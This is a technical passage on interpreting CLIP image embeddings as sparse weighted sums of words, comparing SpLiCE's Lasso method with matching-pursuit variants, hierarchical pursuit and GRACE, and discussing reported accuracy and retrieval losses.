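1. Start with the whole image embedding as the remainder.
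2. Find the word most similar to the remainder and add it to the list.
3. Refit the weights of all the words on the list by least squares.
4. Subtract the new sum from the image embedding to get the next remainder, and return to step 2 until the list is long enough or the remainder is small.

In the three-word example, "beach" comes first with a weight of 0.96 and leaves the remainder (−0.168, 0.224). The remainder's dot product is 0.224 with "sea" and −0.168 with "sand", so "sea" comes next. Refitting gives 0.75 for "beach" and 0.35 for "sea", which reproduces the image embedding exactly.

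Plain matching pursuit lacks the refitting in step 3, so it never revises a weight when it adds another word. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) explains, its remainder is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latest word chosen, whereas refitting makes the remainder perpendicular to every word chosen so far. In the example, plain matching pursuit would leave "beach" at 0.96 and add 0.224 times "sea", leaving a remainder of (−0.168, 0). No word has a positive dot product with this remainder, so if weights must be nonnegative, the procedure stops there, at a cosine of 0.993.

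Costa and colleagues use plain matching pursuit inside a sparse autoencoder, with a learned dictionary instead of words. They value it because each step lowers the reconstruction error and because it lets them add more directions later without retraining. Adding words to a greedily chosen list also keeps the earlier words, although refitting changes their weights. With the Lasso, changing λ can remove words as well as add them.

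The closest predecessor of SpLiCE is a 2023 method by Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, a form of orthogonal matching pursuit that later papers call IP-OMP. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, describe it as repeatedly choosing the concept that best explains what the concepts already chosen leave unexplained. The standard procedure chooses the word whose cosine with this remainder has the largest *absolute* value, so it can choose a word that points away from the remainder. For the horse in an empty studio, it would choose "horse" first, then "meadow" with a weight of −0.75.

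The nonnegative version skips taking the absolute value in step 2 and refits with nonnegative least squares in step 3. It would stop after "horse", because "meadow" has a negative dot product with the remainder. The refit can also undo a poor choice by reducing an earlier word's weight to zero.

**Rewarding related words.** Gentile and colleagues found that nonnegative matching pursuit can produce a list of words that have little to do with one another, since it selects them only for the fit. Their variant, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), adds a bonus for similarity to the words already on the list. If S is the set of those words and r is the remainder, the next word is the one with the highest

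$$r \cdot c_i + \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} c_i \cdot c_j,$$

where the constant κ sets the size of the bonus. (Gentile and colleagues write λ for it.) At κ = 0 the method is ordinary nonnegative matching pursuit. With κ = 0.3 and five words, one direction in CLIP's image encoder became 0.31 "pink red", 0.16 "red telephone", 0.15 "red and white factors" and 0.15 "scarlet reds", plus a fifth term.

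COMP seems reasonable for directions inside an encoder if each direction represents one thing, but photographs often contain unrelated things. Suppose an image is 0.97 times "horse" plus 0.24 times "beach", with the two words at right angles, and "mare" has a cosine of 0.9 with "horse" and 0 with "beach". After choosing "horse", COMP with κ = 0.3 gives "beach" a score of 0.24 and "mare" a score of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. It therefore adds "mare", which doesn't improve the fit and gets a weight of zero in the refit. Gentile and colleagues applied COMP only to encoder weights, so their results don't show how often this would happen with images.

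**Following a hierarchy.** Nguyen and colleagues restrict the choice of concepts in a different way. They arrange the concepts in a tree, such as animal, mammal, cat, and build the dictionary from the differences between each concept and its parent. The embedding of "cat" is then a sum along a path:

$$\text{cat} = \text{animal} + (\text{mammal} - \text{animal}) + (\text{cat} - \text{mammal}).$$

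The search starts at the root, and each step considers only the children of the last node it reached. In WordNet, the hierarchy used for ImageNet, a node has at most 25 children and there are 14 levels. A wrong choice near the root would lead to wrong choices below it, so the procedure keeps several partial paths and continues those with the smallest remainders. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a small subset of ImageNet, it identified the concepts on an image's correct path more accurately than orthogonal matching pursuit with the same dictionary.

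Part of this advantage is automatic, because the method can only return concepts that form a path, while orthogonal matching pursuit can pick any concept in the tree. The restriction also prevents the method from fully describing an image that belongs to two branches, such as a horse on a beach, because a single path can cover only one of them. Nguyen and colleagues build the dictionary from image embeddings rather than word embeddings. They average CLIP's image embeddings for each class and then average these upwards through the tree, so they need labelled images but avoid the image-text offset.

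A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first describes its input in terms of named concepts, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Yamaguchi and colleagues' zero-shot version retrieves candidate concepts for an image, then runs a regression on only those candidates, which makes much larger vocabularies practical.

By the Lasso condition, a word with a positive weight satisfies $c_i \cdot z = \lambda + c_i \cdot Cw$. Its cosine with the image is therefore at least λ, unless its dot product with the weighted sum $Cw$ is negative. Retrieving every word with a cosine above λ would lose little. Retrieving a fixed number is riskier, because near-synonyms can take up the places of words for other concepts. To check for missed words, one can compute the dot product of every word in the vocabulary with the final remainder. Any word whose dot product exceeds λ should have been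 a candidate, and one can add it and solve again.

### When more than one list fits

The 15,000 words in the vocabulary cannot all be at right angles to one another, because a space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular vectors. If they were, the choice of method would hardly matter. Mairal and colleagues show that in that case the best k-term sum consists of the k terms with the largest dot products, and the Lasso also keeps the largest ones, with reduced weights.

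When words overlap, different lists can give the same sum. In the three-word example, 0.75 "beach" + 0.35 "sea" reproduces the image exactly, and so does 0.6 "sand" + 0.8 "sea". Both lists have two words, so we can't choose between them by counting words. The Lasso selects the first because its total weight is 1.1 rather than 1.4. This rule is consistent, but it doesn't take into account whether the photograph shows a beach or some sand next to the sea.

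A classical result says when this cannot happen. Let μ, the coherence of the vocabulary, be the largest absolute cosine between two different words. If an embedding is an exact sum of fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big)$$

words, no other sum with as few words equals it. To see why, suppose two different sums of at most k words each were equal. Subtracting one from the other gives $\sum_i x_i c_i = 0$ with at most 2k words. Take the word j with the largest coefficient in absolute value and form the dot product with $c_j$:

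$$|x_j| = \Big|\sum_{i \ne j} x_i\, c_i \cdot c_j\Big| \le (2k - 1)\,\mu\,|x_j|.$$

This requires $(2k-1)\mu \ge 1$, so k must be at least (1 + 1/μ)/2. When k is below this limit, orthogonal matching pursuit also finds the right words, as does minimizing the total absolute weight among all exact sums.

The guarantee is very weak for CLIP's vocabulary. SpLiCE's pruning of similar words allows cosines of up to 0.9, and at μ = 0.9 the limit is 1.06, so the guarantee covers only lists of one word. Centering probably lowers a cosine of 0.9 to about 0.7, but that raises the limit only to 1.2, which is still one word. Centering can also increase μ, because pairs that are less similar than average end up with negative cosines and μ is computed from absolute values.

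A better vocabulary could not improve the guarantee much. By the Welch bound, any m vectors of length one in d dimensions have a coherence of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m - d}{d(m - 1)}},$$

which is 0.043 for m = 15,000 and d = 512. Even with the best possible arrangement, the guarantee would cover at most 12 words, close to the bottom of the 10 to 30 that Bhalla and colleagues recommend.

This is a worst-case bound, however, and a single pair of near-synonyms determines μ for the whole vocabulary. An image of a horse on a beach may have a unique short description even if "staring" and "gazing" are almost the same vector. The guarantee also assumes an exact sum, while real image embeddings are only roughly sums of words. So when the guarantee fails, the list may still be right, but a different list might fit as well.

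Failures occur just above the limit. Let "horse" be (1, 0, 0), "beach" (0, 1, 0) and "donkey ride" (0.57, 0.57, 0.6), where the third coordinate stands for something the picture lacks. The image is 0.71 "horse" + 0.71 "beach". Here μ is 0.57, so the guarantee covers one word but not two. "Donkey ride" has the highest cosine with the image, 0.80, so matching pursuit picks it first. Limited to two words, it stops at 0.59 "donkey ride" + 0.37 "horse" (or "beach", which ties), with a cosine of 0.86. With a third word it would find the exact sum and reduce "donkey ride" to zero. The Lasso at λ = 0.2 gives 0.47 "horse", 0.47 "beach" and 0.07 "donkey ride", which is closer to the true weights but still includes "donkey ride".

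Near-synonyms affect the two methods differently. Suppose "horse" and "mare" have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and of 0.5 with the image, while "beach" is perpendicular to both and has a cosine of 0.2 with the image. At λ = 0.25, the Lasso gives "horse" and "mare" weights of 0.13 each and leaves out "beach". Matching pursuit first picks one of the animal words, say "horse". "Mare" then has a dot product of only 0.05 with the remainder, so it picks "beach" second. Matching pursuit's list therefore covers more of the scene with the same number of words, while the Lasso's list contains two names for the same animal, much like the list for the foal.

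The split between near-synonyms is also unstable. Suppose "horse" and "mare" have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and the image has a cosine of 0.50 with each word. If the image's cosine rises to 0.52 with "horse" and falls to 0.48 with "mare", the Lasso weights change from 0.13 each to 0.27 for "horse" and zero for "mare". A slight change in the picture, such as recompression, could be enough to cause this. If the two words had a cosine of 0.7 with each other, the weights would only change from 0.15 each to 0.21 and 0.08. The absence of "mare" from a list is therefore poor evidence that two images differ. The total weight for the two words is much steadier, rising only from 0.26 to 0.27 in the first case, so comparisons between images should add up the weights of near-synonyms first.

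## How much accuracy survives at each sparsity

A sum of ten or twenty words rarely reproduces an image embedding exactly, so using the sum in place of the embedding loses some information. On everyday categories, SpLiCE's sums of 20 to 35 words classify images almost as well as CLIP does. The losses were much larger in later tests on ImageNet, bird species and matching images with captions.

### How researchers measure the loss

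The simplest measure is the reconstruction cosine, $z_0 \cdot \hat z_0$, between the original embedding and the one rebuilt from words. It treats all directions alike. If JPEG artifacts and a horse contribute components of equal length to the embedding, losing either component lowers the cosine by the same amount.

The other measures use the reconstructed embedding in a task. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images whose reconstructed embeddings are assigned to the right class. Retrieval ranks captions by their similarity to an image, or images by their similarity to a caption. Recall at k is the share of searches with a correct match in the top k results. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled embeddings. Unlike zero-shot classification, it can use any direction that helps distinguish the classes, even if no class sentence points that way.

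Accuracy does not show whether the reconstruction makes CLIP's predictions or different ones. CLIP and the reconstruction could each be right about 60 of 100 pictures and give the same answer for only 20 of them. Prediction agreement measures this directly. For n images, with $\hat y(\cdot)$ for the predicted class, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \hat y(\hat z_i) = \hat y(z_i)\,\},$$

where $z_i$ is the original embedding of image i and $\hat z_i$ the reconstructed one. A shared mistake counts as agreement. Bhalla and colleagues report accuracy, while Peirone and colleagues report both accuracy and agreement. They take their definition of agreement from *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model*, which presents a rival method called EXPLAIN-R.

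### SpLiCE's own results

Bhalla and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, an image encoder that returns 512 numbers, and used the template "A photo of a {}" for every class. They compared the LAION words with random vectors and with the two dictionaries learned from MSCOCO images and captions. They learned these two by optimizing the directions and the weights together. All four dictionaries have 15,000 entries, which makes the comparison fair, because a larger dictionary gives the solver more chances to find a good fit by luck.

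Luck goes a long way with 15,000 entries. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between an image and a random vector has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. The 20 most similar of 15,000 random vectors lie on average about 3.3 standard deviations above zero, so their cosines with the image average about 0.145. Adding these 20 vectors with equal weights gives a sum whose cosine with the image is roughly

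$$\frac{20 \times 0.145}{\sqrt{20 + 20 \times 19 \times 0.145^2}} \approx 0.55.$$

Fitted weights would give a somewhat higher cosine, so a centered reconstruction cosine of 0.55 from 20 words would not be evidence that the words describe the picture. This helps explain why Bhalla and colleagues often found about the same cosine with random vectors as with words.

Zero-shot accuracy separates the dictionaries much better, and here the words were clearly ahead. Bhalla and colleagues give these figures for the words:

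| Dataset | Words per image | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 20–35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VOC2007 | 20–35 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR100 | 512 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| MIT States | 512 | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet | 512 | 0.552 | 0.552 |

Bhalla and colleagues call the drop in accuracy at 20 to 35 words minor. That is fair for STL10's ten classes of animals and vehicles and for SUN397's scenes, but less so for VOC2007, where the error rate rose from 8% to 17%. VOC2007 pictures often show several kinds of object, so a short list of words may give the most weight to the wrong one, though the paper did not investigate the cause. On CelebA's portraits, accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for gender and from 0.91 to 0.88 for whether the person wears glasses.

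At 512 words, SpLiCE recovers all of CLIP's accuracy, but the list then has as many words as the embedding has coordinates and is too long to read as a description. The reconstructed embeddings still differ from the originals, since they score 1.8 points higher on CIFAR100, which means at least 1.8% of the predictions there differ from CLIP's. For ImageNet, Bhalla and colleagues plot accuracy at shorter lengths but give a number only for 512 words, so the match at 0.552 doesn't show how accurate SpLiCE is with lists short enough to read.

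They also repeated the reconstruction and classification tests on a version of OpenAI's CLIP that uses the older ResNet50 image encoder, with a vocabulary of 10,000 single words. The results were similar relative to that model's accuracy, which was much lower.

The retrieval test ranked images and captions within random subsets of 1,024 MSCOCO pairs. Words did better than the other three dictionaries when lists were short, but this comparison doesn't show how close they came to CLIP.

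Bhalla and colleagues tested linear probes on embeddings reconstructed from words. On CIFAR100, a probe trained on CLIP's original embeddings scored 0.96 on reconstructions averaging 3 or 6 words and 0.97 on those averaging 23 or 117. A probe trained on reconstructions scored 0.95 at all four lengths, and one trained and tested on CLIP's original embeddings scored 0.97. On MIT States, every score with 4 to 27 words was between 0.882 and 0.884, compared with 0.883 for CLIP's original embeddings.

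Probe accuracy barely changes between 3 and 117 words, so it can't show which length is better. A probe needs only enough information to separate the classes it was trained on, and three weighted words may be enough to tell "camel" from "lamp". The scores are also surprisingly high. On CIFAR100, the probe trained on three-word reconstructions scores 0.95, while CLIP's zero-shot accuracy with the full embedding is 0.75. Training on labelled images explains some of this difference, but Bhalla and colleagues do not discuss why it is so large.

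### The ablation

Bhalla and colleagues ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the method at a time to see what it contributes. They allowed negative weights, omitted the centering, or replaced the LAION words with a vocabulary written by a language model. For each variant, they measured zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction cosine on CIFAR100, and how close the words in the list are to the words people used in MSCOCO captions.

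For the third measure, they split each caption into words, dropped words such as "the" and "of", and embedded the rest. They then took every word with a nonzero weight in the decomposition and computed the Hausdorff distance between the two sets. For sets A and B it is

$$d_H(A, B) = \max\Big(\max_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B} d(a,b),\ \max_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A} d(a,b)\Big).$$

It is the largest distance from any listed word to its nearest caption word, or from any caption word to its nearest listed word. A low value means that every word in either set has a similar word in the other.

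Suppose the caption words are "foal", "horse" and "beach", and the list is "mare", "sand" and "kissing". In this invented example, every word has a counterpart within 0.5 except "kissing", whose nearest caption word is 0.9 away. The Hausdorff distance is then 0.9, but without "kissing" it would be at most 0.5. One stray word determines the result, however small its weight. The measure also penalizes correct words that the caption writer left out, as people usually do with "macro shot". Longer lists are more likely to contain a word of either kind, so one should compare variants at equal length.

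Omitting the centering worsened all three scores, and using the language model's vocabulary worsened accuracy and cosine. Allowing negative weights raised the cosine slightly but made the word lists less similar to the captions, because words with negative weights often name things that are not in the picture.

The result for negative weights follows partly from the measure. It counts every word with a nonzero weight, so a weight of −0.1 on "meadow" is scored as if it meant the picture contained a meadow. A person who read the sign correctly would take it to mean there was no meadow, which is consistent with the caption. Still, the ablation shows that negative weights add words people don't use for the picture and improve reconstruction only a little, which is a good reason to exclude them when the goal is a list of things in the picture. Centering has the strongest support of the three choices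 because it improved every score, including two that do not depend on captions.

### Larger losses in later tests

Peirone and colleagues used SpLiCE as a baseline for GRACE, which they trained on ImageNet. They used CLIP ViT-B/32 and, for SpLiCE, a LAION vocabulary of 15,000 entries. SpLiCE's accuracy on ImageNet was 42.9%, compared with 61.9% for CLIP, and predictions from its reconstructions matched CLIP's for 51.3% of the images.

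Given these three figures, CLIP and the reconstruction can agree on the right class for at most 42.9% of the images, so the reconstruction must repeat CLIP's mistake on at least 8.4%. The two predicted the same class for 51.8% of images on Food101 and 26.1% on Flowers102.

Retrieval suffered more than classification:

| Search | CLIP, recall at 1 | SpLiCE, recall at 1 | CLIP, recall at 10 | SpLiCE, recall at 10 |
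|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, image to text | 67.2% | 36.4% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Flickr30k, text to image | 63.6% | 36.8% | 92.3% | 74.2% |
| MSCOCO, image to text | 51.9% | 32.3% | 90.2% | 76.4% |
| MSCOCO, text to image | 47.5% | 29.9% | 87.1% | 73.0% |

A correct match is often still among the top ten but no longer first, as one would expect from a short list of words. "Horse" and "beach" are enough to find the captions about horses on beaches, but choosing among them requires details that classification seldom needs, such as who is riding and which horse is brown.

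Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, also ran SpLiCE as a baseline for a method of their own. They used the official code with default settings on CLIP's ResNet50 version. Their experiment divides each dataset's classes into 80% for training and 20% held out. SpLiCE needs no training, so for SpLiCE the division only produces two accuracy figures per dataset. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 0.513 to 0.275 on the larger group and from 0.548 to 0.331 on the smaller one. Combining the groups in proportion to their numbers of classes gives:

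| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.36 | 0.28 | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 67% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.69 | 0.38 | 55% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.52 | 0.29 | 55% |
| CUB (bird species) | 0.47 | 0.09 | 19% |

SpLiCE does best on scenes, as it did on SUN397 among the larger datasets in Bhalla and colleagues' results. It does by far the worst on bird species, and the low agreement on Flowers102 fits this pattern. The number of classes seems to matter less than whether common words can tell them apart, because SpLiCE keeps the same share of accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes as on all 1,000.

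### Do the results contradict each other?

The later figures look much worse than Bhalla and colleagues' own, but the experiments differ in several ways.

The two papers use different CLIP models, although both are called ViT-B/32. Bhalla and colleagues' model is 55.2% accurate on ImageNet, and Peirone and colleagues' is 61.9% accurate. Peirone and colleagues cite OpenAI's original CLIP, for which a LAION vocabulary may be less suitable.

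Both vocabularies have 15,000 entries from LAION. Peirone and colleagues don't mention adding class names, so the fair comparison is with Bhalla and colleagues' general vocabulary, which also did noticeably worse on ImageNet than the version with class names.

The largest gap in the comparison is missing data on sparsity. Peirone and colleagues give SpLiCE's penalty only for their video experiments, where λ = 0.1 led to about 42 words on one benchmark and 38 on another. If they used a similar penalty for images, the lists were longer than the 20 to 35 words in Bhalla and colleagues' table, and list length would not explain the lower accuracy. With a penalty of 0.25, the lists would be shorter, and some of the loss would come from using fewer words. Ozdemir and colleagues do not give the number of words either.

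The studies might also differ in how they center the embeddings. Peirone and colleagues summarize SpLiCE with a formula that omits centering, though this may just be shorthand. Skipping centering would lower all the scores, as the ablation showed. Ozdemir and colleagues used the official code, so they are less likely to have skipped it, and they still found a large loss. A different model also needs its own image mean, because the coordinates of separately trained models are unrelated.

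Peirone and colleagues may have taken their SpLiCE and original EXPLAIN-R results from the earlier EXPLAIN-R paper instead of running SpLiCE themselves. Their table omits SpLiCE's accuracy on Flowers102 and Food101, and the same two figures are missing from the row for EXPLAIN-R's original results. Both later papers also promote competing methods, so their authors had little reason to tune SpLiCE for each dataset.

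These results don't contradict each other, because Bhalla and colleagues' figures for 20 to 35 words cover four datasets that neither later paper uses, and their one exact figure for ImageNet is for 512 words. Most plausibly, a short list keeps most of CLIP's accuracy on scenes and common objects but loses a third to a half of it on ImageNet with a general vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues' claim that SpLiCE closely approximates CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is too broad without that limit. Measuring accuracy, agreement and the number of words in the same ImageNet run, with and without class names, would settle most of what remains unclear.

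### Why the cosine is low when accuracy is decent

A low reconstruction cosine does not have to hurt classification. Let a centered image embedding be

$$z = 0.6\,s + 0.8\,n,$$

where s is the part that words can describe and n is perpendicular to every word and every class sentence. A list that recovers s perfectly has a cosine of only 0.6 with the image, yet it ranks the classes in the same order as z. A dictionary that reproduced n and nothing else would reach a cosine of 0.8 and be useless for classification.

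Bhalla and colleagues believe that real embeddings resemble this example, with non-semantic noise as n. The camera-trace experiments confirm that such noise exists.

Peirone and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that text vectors can't fully reconstruct an image embedding because image and text embeddings have different geometries. If so, the missing part may contain plenty of meaning, encoded in directions the text encoder doesn't use. The earlier finding about attributes is an example, since CLIP's image embeddings record which object is red, but in a form that the text embeddings don't match.

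The dictionary that Bhalla and colleagues learned from MSCOCO images reconstructs the original image embeddings more closely than the words do, as one would expect of directions fitted to such embeddings, but it classifies less accurately. So a higher cosine similarity to the original embeddings does not by itself bring better accuracy. The noise explanation predicts this, because some terms in a dictionary fitted to whole embeddings will represent camera traces and lighting.

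The geometry explanation also predicts this result. Directions learned from images can follow the image encoder's geometry, so they fit images better. They could still classify worse because of how the Lasso works, whatever the missing part $z - Cw$ contains. With a word dictionary, the missing part has the same dot product, λ, with every word on the list, so dropping it lowers all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Class sentences tend to lie near vocabulary words, so their order is partly protected too. With a learned image dictionary, dropping the missing part lowers the scores of the learned directions equally, but this doesn't protect the order of the class sentences. The comparison shows that cosine and accuracy measure different things, but it doesn't show whether the noise or the geometry explanation is correct.

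The retrieval results are more informative. With short word lists, recall on Flickr30k falls from 67.2% to 36.4%. Captions describe what is in a picture and rarely mention its compression or camera, so losing only non-semantic noise should not cause this drop. The missing part must include content that helps identify the right caption. Noise can still account for some of the low cosine, perhaps most of it.

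That does not prove Peirone and colleagues right, because the lists may be too short. Their claim that different geometries prevent a full reconstruction is also too strong for centered embeddings, which 512 words can in principle reproduce exactly. Consistent with this, CLIP's accuracy recovers at 512 words. A mismatch in geometry would instead increase the number of words needed, so that expressing one visual property might take many. Peirone and colleagues do find that prediction agreement on a video benchmark rises from 67% to 78% when GRACE may rotate the word vectors. But GRACE does not subtract the means, so part of the improvement could come from correcting the usual offset between image and text embeddings.

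Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, blame the fixed vocabulary. They show mathematically that a decomposition can have reconstruction errors when its predefined concepts do not match the ones that generated the data. Their method instead finds the main directions of variation in the image embeddings and rotates them, keeping them perpendicular, so that each image has large weights on a few directions and small weights on the rest. They then label each direction with the text descriptions that fit it best. This avoids representing images with a poorly matched set of words, but the labels are still only the nearest available descriptions.

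The vocabulary explanation fits the species results well. Adding class names helped on ImageNet, and SpLiCE did worst on birds, whose names are rare in web captions. It explains less about ordinary scenes, since 15,000 words should cover most of what their captions mention. It also overlaps with the geometry explanation, because the solver lacks a suitable vector whether a word is missing or its text embedding points the wrong way for images.

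Decomposing texts instead of images removes the mismatch between modalities. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) does this with *PromptSpLiCE*, which decomposes the text prompts used in classification, including prompts that a program has optimized into something other than ordinary sentences. With about 450 nonzero weights, the reconstruction cosine of the optimized prompts averaged 0.98 over 11 datasets. A good fit is not surprising, because 450 words is close to the 512 coordinates of a typical small CLIP model. The reconstruction also includes the mean that the method adds back. If that mean is as long as the estimate for SpLiCE's vocabulary, about 0.81, a reconstruction with no words would already have a cosine of about 0.81 with a typical text embedding. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurate lists of 20 words are, for texts or for images.

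A more direct test would search for each image's caption using only the part of the embedding that SpLiCE discards, which is what remains after subtracting the image mean and the word sum. If this remainder is noise, the right caption should come first about as often as by chance. If it comes first more often, the remainder contains meaning that the text encoder can still match, and a longer list or a better vocabulary should recover it. If the search fails, a linear map trained on other image-caption pairs could show whether the meaning is there in a different geometry. A search that succeeds only with the map would support Peirone and colleagues' explanation.

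## Learning the decomposition across many images

SpLiCE decomposes each image's embedding independently, so two photographs of the same horse may get different words. This is Peirone and colleagues' main objection to SpLiCE. They and others have developed methods that use a whole collection of images to learn either how to assign word weights or which directions to use instead of words.

The objection applies to the weights more than to the sums. At the Lasso solution, no word has a dot product above λ with the remainder $z - Cw$, and the remainder is the vector closest to z that meets this condition. It follows that two similar images always get similar sums:

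$$\|Cw - Cw'\| \le \|z - z'\|.$$

The weights can change much more. In the earlier example with "horse" and "mare", the image's cosines with the two words changed by only 0.02 and the sum moved by 0.06, but the weight of "horse" doubled and "mare" disappeared. This matters to anyone who compares word lists across images. Peirone and colleagues also warn of "shortcut learning", which usually means that a trained model relies on accidental cues. SpLiCE learns nothing from one image to the next, so the term fits it poorly.

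### How GRACE assigns the weights

GRACE keeps CLIP and the vocabulary fixed. It learns a function that produces word weights for any image, along with a single rotation of all the word vectors. The steps for an image embedding z are:

1. Compute the cosine $\alpha_j$ between z and each word j.
2. Feed z into a small neural network, the gate $H$, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for each word, and multiply each cosine by its number.
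3. Divide the results by τ = 0.05 and apply a softmax, which makes all the weights positive and gives them a total of 1.
4. Add up the weighted words and rotate the sum.

In symbols, with ⊙ for multiplying entry by entry and Q for the rotation,

$$w = \text{softmax}\big(\alpha \odot H(z)/\tau\big), \qquad \tilde z = QCw.$$

The gate is there because near-synonyms all have similar cosines with an image. An example with invented numbers and only four words shows its effect:

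| Word | Cosine | Weight without gate | Gate | Weight with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.27 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.72 |
| mare | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| beach | 0.22 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.27 |
| tokyo | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Peirone and colleagues checked this on ImageNet using their 120 groups of similar words. The 25 strongest words for a class came from a median of 16 groups with the gate and 9 without it.

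The gate also weakens the link between a word's weight and its similarity to the image. If the gate returned 0.5 for "horse" and 1 for "tokyo", "tokyo" would get about twice the weight of "horse" despite its lower cosine. Training could favour these values whenever they improve the reconstruction. This may be another reason why "tokyo" ranks first in GRACE's list for rickshaws.

The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. A word with a fully closed gate still contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, while "horse" in the example contributes $e^{5.4}$, or 221. This hardly matters with four words, but GRACE's vocabulary for photographs has 18,490. If the gates for the other 18,486 were all closed, the weight of "horse" would fall from 72% to 1.2%, and the closed words would share 98% of the total. A reader therefore has to choose where to cut off the list, and the words below the cutoff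 may still make up much of the sum.

The many small weights do something useful, however. Since the weights add up to 1, the reconstruction always contains the whole vocabulary mean $\mu_V$:

$$\tilde z = Q\mu_V + Q\sum_j w_j\,(c_j - \mu_V),$$

where $c_j$ is the original, uncentered embedding of word j. The first term is the same for every image. If Q turns $\mu_V$ towards the image mean, the rotation corrects much of the image-text offset without any explicit centering.

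A rotation preserves the angles between words, so "horse" stays close to "mare" and far from "beach". Peirone and colleagues also tried a linear map that didn't have to preserve these angles. On EgoMCQ, the video retrieval test, it raised prediction agreement from 77.9% to 79.9%, but the word weights matched human judgments of similarity less well.

### What GRACE learns from

GRACE does not require the reconstruction to equal the original embedding. It tries to preserve how the images in a training batch relate to one another, using two losses. The first treats each reconstruction as a search query and the original embeddings in the batch as candidates:

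$$-\sum_i \log \frac{e^{\tilde z_i\cdot z_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\tilde z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}.$$

It is low when each reconstruction is closer to its own image than to the others. The second loss compares all pairs of images before and after reconstruction:

$$\sum_{i,k}\big(\tilde z_i\cdot\tilde z_k - z_i\cdot z_k\big)^2.$$

If the embeddings of two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their reconstructions should too. Both formulas use unit vectors. Rotating all the reconstructions together would leave the second loss unchanged, so only the first loss keeps each reconstruction close to its original embedding.

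The second loss probably can't get close to zero. $\mu_V$ has a squared length of about 0.66, by the earlier estimate for SpLiCE's vocabulary. Since every reconstruction contains $\mu_V$, two unrelated reconstructions would have an average cosine of at least 0.66, unless the words GRACE uses differ as a group from the vocabulary average. But two MSCOCO images have an average cosine of only about 0.3.

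Two more losses act on the weights. An ℓ1 penalty would be useless for sparsity, because the weights always add up to 1. GRACE instead minimizes

$$(1-\omega)\sum_j \log(w_j + \epsilon),$$

where ω is between 0 and 1 and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. This favours unequal weights. For two words, the sum of the logarithms is −1.39 if both have a weight of 0.5, and −2.41 if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

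The last loss addresses the original objection. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of weights differ, from 0 if they are identical to log 2 if they have no words in common. Training lowers the divergence between images of the same category and raises it between images of different categories. This requires category labels, and Peirone and colleagues used the ImageNet classes.

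Such labels are a crude guide to which images should share words. In a random batch of 512 ImageNet images, only about 131 of the 130,816 pairs are from the same class. The loss therefore mostly pushes word lists apart, even those of a poodle and a retriever, which should share "dog".

A test on videos suggests that the consistency loss contributes little. Peirone and colleagues trained sparse linear classifiers to recognize 25 kinds of activity, such as cooking, from the word weights alone. They then scored, from 0 to 100, how far each word counted towards just one activity. The score was 8.9 for SpLiCE, 53.4 for GRACE without the loss and 53.9 with it, so nearly all of the difference between SpLiCE and GRACE comes from the rest of the method.

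The classifiers used about 28 words with GRACE's weights and 633 with SpLiCE's, but they predicted better with SpLiCE's, with a mean average precision of 86.1 compared with 73.3. GRACE's weights contain less of the information needed for this task. The word counts also depend on the scale of the weights unless one standardizes them first, because small weights need large coefficients, which the classifiers' ℓ1 penalty discourages.

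### GRACE's results on photographs

After training on ImageNet, GRACE reached 48.0% accuracy on that dataset (versus 42.9% for SpLiCE) and 60.2% prediction agreement (versus 51.3%). On Flickr30k, it ranked the right caption first for 48.5% of the images, compared with 36.4% for SpLiCE. CLIP scores 61.9% on ImageNet and 67.2% on Flickr30k, so GRACE closes less than half of the gap between SpLiCE and CLIP on both datasets.

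GRACE used the ImageNet vocabulary in this comparison and SpLiCE used LAION's, but this difference explains little of the gap on ImageNet or Flickr30k. GRACE's accuracy on ImageNet hardly depends on which vocabulary it uses, and with LAION's words it still ranked the right caption first for 48.2% of the Flickr30k images. The vocabulary matters more for flower species, where using LAION's words reduces GRACE's lead over SpLiCE in agreement from 15.7 points to 5.8.

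GRACE also had an advantage on ImageNet because it trained on labelled images from the same 1,000 classes used in the test. The Food101 results are better evidence because GRACE did not train on that dataset. With the LAION vocabulary, GRACE's agreement on Food101 was 64.8%, compared with 51.8% for SpLiCE. Peirone and colleagues also split the ImageNet classes so that the training and test classes shared as few concepts as possible, and the results stayed close to those of the model trained on all the classes.

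List length is a bigger problem for the comparison. SpLiCE rebuilds the embedding from the words on its list, while GRACE's reconstruction uses the whole vocabulary, including thousands of words with tiny weights. It would be fairer to keep only GRACE's 20 highest weights, rebuild the embedding from those and classify again.

### EXPLAIN-R: evidence from captions

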